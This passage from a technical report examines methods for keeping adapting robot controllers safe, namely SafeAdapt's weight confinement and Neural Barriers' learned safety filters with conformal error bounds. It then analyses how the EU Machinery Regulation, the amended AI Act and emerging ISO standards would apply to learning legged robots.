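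The program then searches for the largest box of weights, with one interval per weight, in which every policy chooses a safe action in every listed state. It bounds the network's outputs over the box with interval bound propagation, which verifiers normally apply to intervals of inputs. The search needs a quantity that varies smoothly with the weights, so it uses the total probability that the policy assigns to safe actions. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability exceeds M/(1 + M), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + M). The unsafe actions together have less than 1/(1 + M), so the most probable action is safe.

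With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. Below it, the total probability of the safe actions can rise while the policy switches to an unsafe action. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one 0.40, the policy chooses a safe action. If these change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, it chooses the unsafe one, although the safe total has risen from 0.60 to 0.61.

Once the box is ready, the policy learns the new task with ordinary reinforcement learning. After each step, the program moves any weight outside its interval back to the nearest end.

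### Safety and performance in two grid worlds

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small games. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, and in Poisoned Apple, it collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. The new task has the holes or apples in different places. The policies had two hidden layers, with 64 units each for Frozen Lake and 256 for Poisoned Apple. For comparison, the team also trained policies with no restriction and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard continual-learning method that penalises changes to important weights but doesn't forbid them. These are averages over ten runs:

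| | No restriction | EWC | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake (4 × 4): safe choices in the listed states | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake: safe runs of the original task | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake: success on the new task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple (5 × 5): safe choices in the listed states | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple: safe runs of the original task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
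| Poisoned Apple: reward on the new task | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

At this size, the restriction did not lower the success rate on the new task, but on an 8 × 8 lake SafeAdapt succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 100% for the other two methods. (A rate of 88% matches seven successes in eight runs, although the paper reports ten runs.) On this larger lake, the unrestricted policy chose safely in 49% of the listed states and the EWC policy in 79%, so the certificate makes a real difference to safety.

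SafeAdapt doesn't preserve skill, however. Its reward on the original apple task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as without any restriction. The agent still avoided the poisoned apples but collected fewer good ones.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers only the original task. An agent learning the second lake can fall into that lake's holes because the list contains only the first lake's holes. The guarantee also assumes that the policy always takes its most probable action, but reinforcement learning agents normally try less probable actions to learn their effects. A robot that learned this way in service could take an unsafe action even with every weight inside the box.

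Looking one step ahead is enough in these games because the agent has no momentum. For the cart, which has momentum, the rule would have to forbid leaving the safe set, not just hitting the wall in the next 0.1 seconds, and someone would first have to work out that set. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the rule from a safety filter in future work.

The list must also be finite and complete. ANYmal's simpler walking policy takes 48 numbers as input, and allowing just ten values for each would give 10⁴⁸ states, too many to list.

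The search method that SafeAdapt builds on also has trouble with larger networks. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bounds loosen with depth and that the early layers can end up practically frozen. Suppose each unit in a chain multiplies its input by a weight of 1, and each weight can vary by 10%. Two units can change the output by at most 21%, but ten can multiply it by anything from 0.35 to 2.6. Keeping the output of ten units within 21% would limit each weight to a change of about 2%. The room for change also runs out as tasks accumulate, because the weights have to stay in the overlap of all the boxes.

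A change to the body invalidates the box. With the crates on, the cart needs a w of at least 2.77, so most of the range from 2.1 to 2.9 is unsafe. Learning might raise w, but the certificate doesn't require it to.

### A filter that learns the disturbance

A filter doesn't restrict the main controller's weights. For example, *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Fawn and Scheutz, 2025) steers a simulated robot arm around obstacles by correcting a learned policy's commands, without retraining the policy. But how well a filter works depends on how accurate its model of the robot is, and the model in the X-62A's filter left out wind.

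Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, let the filter learn what its model lacks. They write the robot's motion as

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x),

where f and g are the known model, u is the command and d is an unknown disturbance that may change over time. A small neural network estimates d from recent flight data. Conformal prediction turns its recent errors into a bound D, and the filter then chooses the command closest to the desired one that satisfies a control barrier condition for every disturbance within D of the estimate.

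The unloaded cart at 10 m and 4 m/s had to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more to satisfy its barrier condition. Suppose a tailwind now adds an acceleration that the filter estimates at 0.2 m/s², with an error of at most 0.1 m/s². The braking command must then be at least 0.8 m/s² to cover the worst case. If more data narrow the error bound to 0.02 m/s², the minimum falls to 0.72 m/s². With a bound of 1 m/s², it would be 1.7 m/s², which the brakes may not be able to deliver. A cautious filter is therefore not necessarily safe, because the method assumes that a suitable command exists.

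In the basic design, the filter chooses a command 100 times a second, the error bound updates ten times a second, and the network retrains twice a second. Each new network starts with an empty set of errors, which fills with its errors on data it has not trained on.

### Neural Barriers in simulation and in wind

In the simulations, the robot had to follow a circle that ran inside a spherical obstacle, so the filter had to intervene constantly. The disturbance pulled the robot towards the obstacle, pushed it away, or alternated between the two. The robot never came too close in ten trials per condition, with one obstacle or several. With an earlier adaptive filter, which fits a preset formula instead of a neural network, the robot was too close for over 40% of the time when the disturbance alternated, even after careful tuning.

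Pan and colleagues set the bounds to contain the true disturbance only 60% of the time, because wider bounds made the robot too cautious at the start. In the worst case, the disturbance was outside the bounds 43% of the time and the robot still stayed safe, so the bounds alone can't explain its clean safety record.

For the real test, a 38 g quadrotor flew a figure of eight in a 7.6 m/s wind from three box fans. It had to stay at least 1 m from the centres of two obstacles, and the bounds now aimed for 90%. The table gives averages over five trials:

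| Filter | Time spent too close | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robust filter without learning | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Earlier adaptive filters | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural Barriers, first training after about 4 s of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural Barriers, first training after about 20 s of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural Barriers, trained before the flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| The same, after further training | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

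Neural Barriers was far safer than the earlier adaptive filters and less cautious than the robust one, but it still broke the limit. The version that started learning earliest exceeded it by up to about 12 cm. Pan and colleagues write that the version trained in advance preserved safety throughout, but their table contradicts this. Further training brought the quadrotor closer to the limit and more than tripled the time it spent past the limit.

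### The smoothness assumptions

The robot can't measure the disturbance directly. In the flights, the filter estimated it from the change in velocity between two readings, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting bound is only as good as this estimate. They also offer a bound that avoids the approximation, on the assumption that the disturbance, its estimate and the real and predicted motions all vary smoothly. The limit on the estimate's error is then

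(L₁l₁ + L₂l₂)/2 + (L₂ + 2)q.

Here q bounds the error in the predicted state. L₁ and L₂ bound how steeply the disturbance and its estimate vary with the state, and l₁ and l₂ bound how fast the real and predicted states change. An engineer has to know L₁ in advance, even though the robot is still trying to learn the disturbance. L₁ could be very large at the edge of a fan's airstream.

The published formula also fails in a simple case. Suppose a steady wind accelerates the robot at 1 m/s² while the network predicts no wind. Both are constant, so L₁ and L₂ are zero and the formula reduces to 2q. Over one control step of 0.01 seconds, the predicted speed is wrong by 0.01 m/s. The formula therefore gives an error bound of about 0.02 m/s², when the true error is 1 m/s². The bound is too small because the proof adds up the error over a full second, while the algorithm measures q over a single step.

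In the simulations, the smoothness terms were large enough to hide this problem, and the bound was usually too wide. Under the alternating disturbance with one obstacle, the robot that learned during the run stayed an average of 2.62 m from the obstacle, compared with 0.36 m using the approximate bound and 1.59 m using the robust filter without learning.

### Can past errors calibrate future ones?

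Ordinary conformal prediction requires new errors to come from the same source as the old ones, which a changing wind violates. Neural Barriers therefore gives recent errors more weight. An error k steps old has the weight ρᵏ, with ρ slightly below 1. The method comes from Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, who prove that the chance of staying within the bound is at least

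1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ,

where α is the intended error rate and wᵢ is the scaled weight of past error i. The number dᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the statistics of the whole sequence would change if that error swapped places with the new one. Pan and colleagues quote the guarantee as 1 − α and leave out the loss from drift.

The loss depends on how the disturbance changes. If the errors are independent and their distribution shifts by at most ε per step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, a 90% guarantee falls to 88%, but with ε = 0.001 it falls to 70%. After a sudden change, such as a gust, the loss can be as large as ρᵏ, where k is the number of steps since the change, so the method guarantees nothing in the first moments. This limit takes about 230 steps, or 2.3 seconds at 100 readings a second, to fall to 10 percentage points.

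Discounting old errors faster helps only up to a point. With ρ = 0.9, the formula always assigns more than 10% of the total weight to the unknown new error, so a 90% bound would be infinite. The flight program instead kept only the last 120 errors, which cover about a second of one flight. This removes outdated errors quickly, but the remaining errors are far from independent.

Barber and colleagues simulated data with sudden changes and found that ordinary 90% bounds held 83.5% of the time, while weighted ones held 88.4% of the time. So past errors can be used to calibrate bounds on future errors when conditions drift slowly or have settled after a change. They also point out that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for data unlike anything in the past.

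Adaptive conformal inference avoids assumptions about the data by adjusting the target after every prediction. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) and *When World Models Lie* (2026) both use it for safety filters. The rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a failure lowers αₜ by 0.045, which widens the next bound, and a success raises it by 0.005. The two balance when one bound in ten fails. This guarantee holds however the disturbance changes, but only as a long-run average. A filter could be wrong in every gust and still meet its target if it was right often enough in calm air.

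Another kind of adaptive filter tracks a physical quantity. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) estimate road friction and keep a simulated car's expected chance of staying safe over a set period above a chosen level. Their estimate is a probability distribution, so the filter can allow for uncertainty, but a confident wrong estimate would make the calculated chance wrong.

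### What each approach leaves free

| Approach | Free to change | Fixed | What would invalidate the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify every update | Any weight, once the new proof succeeds | The property and the model of the robot | A change to the body or its surroundings that the model excludes |
| Confine the weights (SafeAdapt) | Weights inside the box, the learning method and the reward | The original task, its list of states and its unsafe actions | A wrong or incomplete list, random exploration, or a changed body |
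| Filter the commands (Neural Barriers) | The whole main controller and the estimate of the disturbance | The safety limit and the modelled effect of each command | A disturbance that changes too abruptly, or a command the motors can't deliver |

Reverification suits occasional updates to small networks. Confinement suits frequent updates when the original task stays the same and engineers can list its dangers. Only the filter responds directly to changes in the robot's surroundings, and engineers could combine it with either of the other methods.

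The filter's fixed part still matters for a robot whose body changes. Pan and colleagues give payloads as an example of what their method should handle, but they tested only wind, and their disturbance d depends on the state, not the command. That suits wind, which pushes a cart whether or not it brakes. The crates weaken the effect of the brakes, so the cart's motion matches the old model exactly while it coasts. The filter would record only tiny errors for a long time and set a narrow bound, and the missing braking power would show up only when the cart needed to stop.

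## The EU Machinery Regulation: what must be shown before sale

From 20 January 2027, a company must assess how a robot's behaviour might change in service before selling it in the European Union. This duty comes from the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), or Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces a 2006 directive. The Regulation requires an independent assessment of learned systems only if they perform a safety function and have "self-evolving behaviour". It doesn't define that term, so it is unclear whether a neural network counts if its weights stay fixed after training.

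The Regulation exempts military machines and research machines for temporary laboratory use, which include most of the prototypes described so far. But it would apply to an arm like IMPROV in a factory, even if the factory built the arm for its own use.

### From risk assessment to CE marking

Before sale, the manufacturer must assess the robot's risks, remove or reduce them, and compile technical documentation. It must then declare that the robot meets the essential health and safety requirements and attach the CE marking. "Risk" means the probability of an injury combined with its severity. The assessment must cover foreseeable misuse, planned software updates and hazards that may arise as the robot's behaviour evolves in the intended way. If an autonomous robot's safety depends on sensor data, the documentation must also describe the system's limitations and how the manufacturer developed,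 tested and validated it.

Manufacturers of most machines carry out this assessment themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories that need a third party. This is a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. It can examine the design, audit the manufacturer's quality system or check each machine individually. Two of the six categories concern machine learning:

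- safety components, sold separately, that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour
- machines with a built-in system of this kind that nobody has sold separately, in which case the notified body assesses only that system

A safety function, such as stopping a robot when a person comes near, carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. According to the Regulation's preamble, the stricter treatment is justified because self-evolving systems depend on data, are opaque, and act with some autonomy.

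### Limits and records

In any machine, a fault in the control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could do so, and this also applies while the machine is learning. Three further duties apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic that operate with varying levels of autonomy:

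- The control system must not cause actions outside the machine's defined task and movement space.
- The machine must be able to record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

A separate log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the sale must remain available for five years after each upload.

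These three duties apply even if the part that learns performs no safety function. They can therefore apply to a walking policy that keeps learning, even when no notified body is required.

The Regulation also requires that a self-propelled machine be able to slow down and stop under every load, speed, ground and gradient condition that the manufacturer allows. The cart's manufacturer would have to design for the crates or prohibit them. A prohibition might not be enough, because loading crates onto a cart is foreseeable misuse.

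### A walking robot in two versions

Suppose a company sells a 50 kg four-legged warehouse robot with a learned walking policy. In the first version, a laser scanner detects people. If someone comes too close, a fixed program takes over from the policy and lowers the robot to the ground. In the second version, a neural network decides when a person is in danger and how the robot should respond.

The table shows how the duties would probably differ. The entries for frozen weights are legal interpretation.

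| Version | Notified body | Task and movement limits for self-evolving machines | One-year decision records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional safety function, frozen walking policy | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Conventional safety function, walking policy keeps learning | No | Yes | Yes, if the safety function uses software |
| Learned safety function, frozen | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
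| Learned safety function, keeps learning | Yes, for the safety system | Yes | Yes |

Other requirements are the same for both versions. The robot must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. Where relevant, it also needs a function that lets a remote supervisor stop it or move it to a safe position, and it must not operate when this function is inactive.

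The first version may be harder to build than it looks. A 50 kg robot can fall on someone if its walking policy fails. If the only protection against this is the policy's ability to keep the robot balanced, the policy arguably performs a safety function itself. To keep the policy out of that role, the fixed program has to lower the robot before a person comes close enough to be hit by a fall. Suppose a falling robot can reach 1 m, detecting a person and lowering the body take 1.5 seconds in total, and the robot moves at 1 m/s towards a person walking towards it at 2 m/s. The program then has to start reacting when the person is still 3 × 1.5 + 1 = 5.5 m away, so in a busy warehouse the robot would spend much of its time on the floor.

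The program also has to lower the robot without using the learned policy. A loss of power must not create a hazard, so a robot that would otherwise collapse might need brakes in its joints or a reserve battery.

### Do frozen weights count as self-evolving?

In ordinary language, a network whose weights never change after delivery doesn't evolve by itself. Recital 55 of the Regulation's preamble supports this reading, because it limits third-party assessment of safety software to systems with self-evolving behaviour and excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving".

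However, the same recital describes the excluded software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, and engineers train a neural network rather than program its responses. A frozen network can be as opaque and dependent on data as one that keeps learning, so some of the reasons for the stricter treatment apply to it too. The first reading still seems stronger, because the second would make the word "self-evolving" almost meaningless. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

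LocoFormer is harder to classify because its weights are fixed but it adapts through its memory. The Regulation refers to evolving behaviour without mentioning weights, so an assessor could reasonably call LocoFormer self-evolving. If fixed weights ruled that out, a manufacturer could avoid the stricter rules by moving adaptation from the weights into a memory.

Freezing the weights doesn't always remove the need for a notified body. Devices that detect people are on another list in the Regulation, whether or not they learn. Manufacturers may assess these devices without a third party only by following harmonised standards (European standards listed in the EU's Official Journal) that cover all the relevant requirements. If no such standard covers a learned person detector, a company that sells one separately needs a notified body even if the weights are frozen.

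A company might also keep the weights frozen in service but upload a retrained network every month. Each network would probably count as frozen, but the manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover the planned updates. For a safety function that learns on the robot itself, the notified body would need to know how far the learning can go. A limit on the weights like SafeAdapt's could help establish this.

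### When the user rebuilds the robot

The Regulation calls a change a substantial modification only if all of the following are true:

- Somebody makes the change, physically or digitally, after the sale or first use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

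A business that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and must reassess the affected machine. Private users who modify a machine for their own use are exempt, although the modified machine may be just as dangerous.

Suppose a factory adds a module that makes a robot arm long enough to tip over unless it is bolted to the floor. If the manufacturer didn't plan for this arrangement, the change is probably substantial, and the factory becomes the manufacturer of the modified arm. If the instructions allow the arrangement and the original assessment covers it, the change is not substantial. A module that gives the robot a new function may also count as "interchangeable equipment", which needs its own CE marking.

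Read literally, the definition can exclude a dangerous change. Suppose a company fits the cart with weaker brakes, which may slow it at only 0.75 m/s². With 10 m of warning, the cart can still stop in time if the company limits its speed to 3.8 m/s. This limit is neither a new protective device nor a measure for stability or strength, so under that reading the change is not substantial, even though the cart could hit the wall without the limit. But the preamble uses the broader phrase "new significant protective measures", so a court could decide that the change is substantial.

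The manufacturer of a modular robot can't assess every possible body one by one, since just five modules of a legged metamachine can form about 100 billion. But under the definition, it matters only whether the manufacturer foresaw or planned the change. A manufacturer could argue that it planned for every assembly that passes a built-in check like IMPROV's. This interpretation is plausible, but the check would have to be good enough to support the original risk assessment. The manufacturer must also design the connectors to prevent dangerous assembly errors or, failing that, mark the parts to prevent them.

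If robots split and merge by themselves, as in Bray and Cheng's simulations, the original manufacturer would probably remain responsible for the resulting configurations, because it planned the changes and no user makes them. Damage such as a broken leg is a fault rather than a planned modification. Repairs are not substantial modifications if they leave the robot compliant with the requirements.

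### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Until July 2026, it listed machinery among the products whose high-risk AI systems would have to meet its detailed requirements directly. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply. The amending law's preamble cites possible overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation as a reason. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational-safety organisation KAN, describes the change as long contentious and presented at short notice.

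The AI requirements will instead become part of the Machinery Regulation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI that reflect those in the AI Act, including the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

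A robot sold in early 2027 will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on learning, but probably not yet the more detailed AI requirements. Once those apply, they may cover more systems than the current rules on self-evolving safety functions. The amended AI Act counts a part as a safety component if its failure endangers people, even if its purpose isn't to protect them. A frozen walking policy could meet that definition, and the new requirements would apply to it if it also met the Act's other conditions for high-risk systems.

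### Standards for legged and humanoid robots

If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its product is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. No suitable harmonised standard exists for legged robots in factories. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a proposal for a new standard, explains which risks existing standards leave out.

| Standard | Covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their integration, but not the risks of moving around | Published |
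| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks, but not robots that balance actively | Published |
| ISO 13482 | Robots outside industrial environments | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-2 | Integration of these robots into applications | Planned |

The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or wheels. The draft sets safety requirements for workplaces that the public can't freely enter, so it does not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls.

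Work on the standard began in July 2025 and was due to take three years, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a robot parts supplier that takes part in the working group. That would mean publication around July 2028, 18 months after the Regulation starts to apply. Even after ISO publishes the standard, the presumption under EU law won't apply until the EU lists a European version in the Official Journal. The German standards body DIN says a European version is in preparation.

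In the meantime, buyers of two-legged robots bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls, according to the trade article *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*. It lists missing standards among the most frequently mentioned barriers to adopting humanoids. China has moved faster with HEIS 2026, which Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes as the only complete national standard specifically for humanoids. It says the Chinese standard certifies the robot's intelligence, while the North American approach certifies the workspace. A Chinese certificate would not create a presumption of conformity in the EU.

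Manufacturers can still sell legged robots without a harmonised standard, but they have to document how they met each requirement. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and also to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. For a learned walking policy, this could include searches for failures like those that made ANYmal fall.

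### Flexible or worst-case evidence

Manufacturers have good arguments for choosing their own evidence. Harmonised standards are voluntary under the Regulation, and manufacturers may use other solutions if the documentation shows that they meet the requirements. If current technology cannot meet an objective, the machine must come as close to it as possible. Since risk includes probability, a measured failure rate is relevant evidence. Requiring a proof for every input would exclude ANYmal's perceptive policy, despite its clean record outdoors. It could also delay improvements, because a robot might have to keep a policy with a known weakness while engineers tried to verify its replacement. Cost also matters because about 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized.

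Safety engineers can reply that the Regulation's central requirements for control systems set no acceptable failure rate. A self-evolving machine must not act outside its defined space, and even a rare departure breaks this requirement. Trials also provide little evidence about conditions they didn't sample, such as the learned attacks on ANYmal.

The amount of testing needed is also a problem. The usual limit for collaborative robots is one dangerous failure per million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a robot meets this limit takes three million hours of operation without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would need 125 days. If the manufacturer retrained the policy every month, it would have to restart the test before finishing.

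The engineers' case is strongest for the safety function, but the crashes of the verified racing cars showed that a worst-case proof also needs trials to check its assumptions. If the safety function is conventional, engineers can reasonably analyse the detector and the stop for the worst case, as with other forms of runtime assurance, and use trials to judge how well the learned policy walks. They cannot separate the safety function from the policy in this way if the robot needs the policy to stay upright while it stops. The manufacturer then has to keep people out of range of a fall or convince an assessor that the policy is reliable enough.
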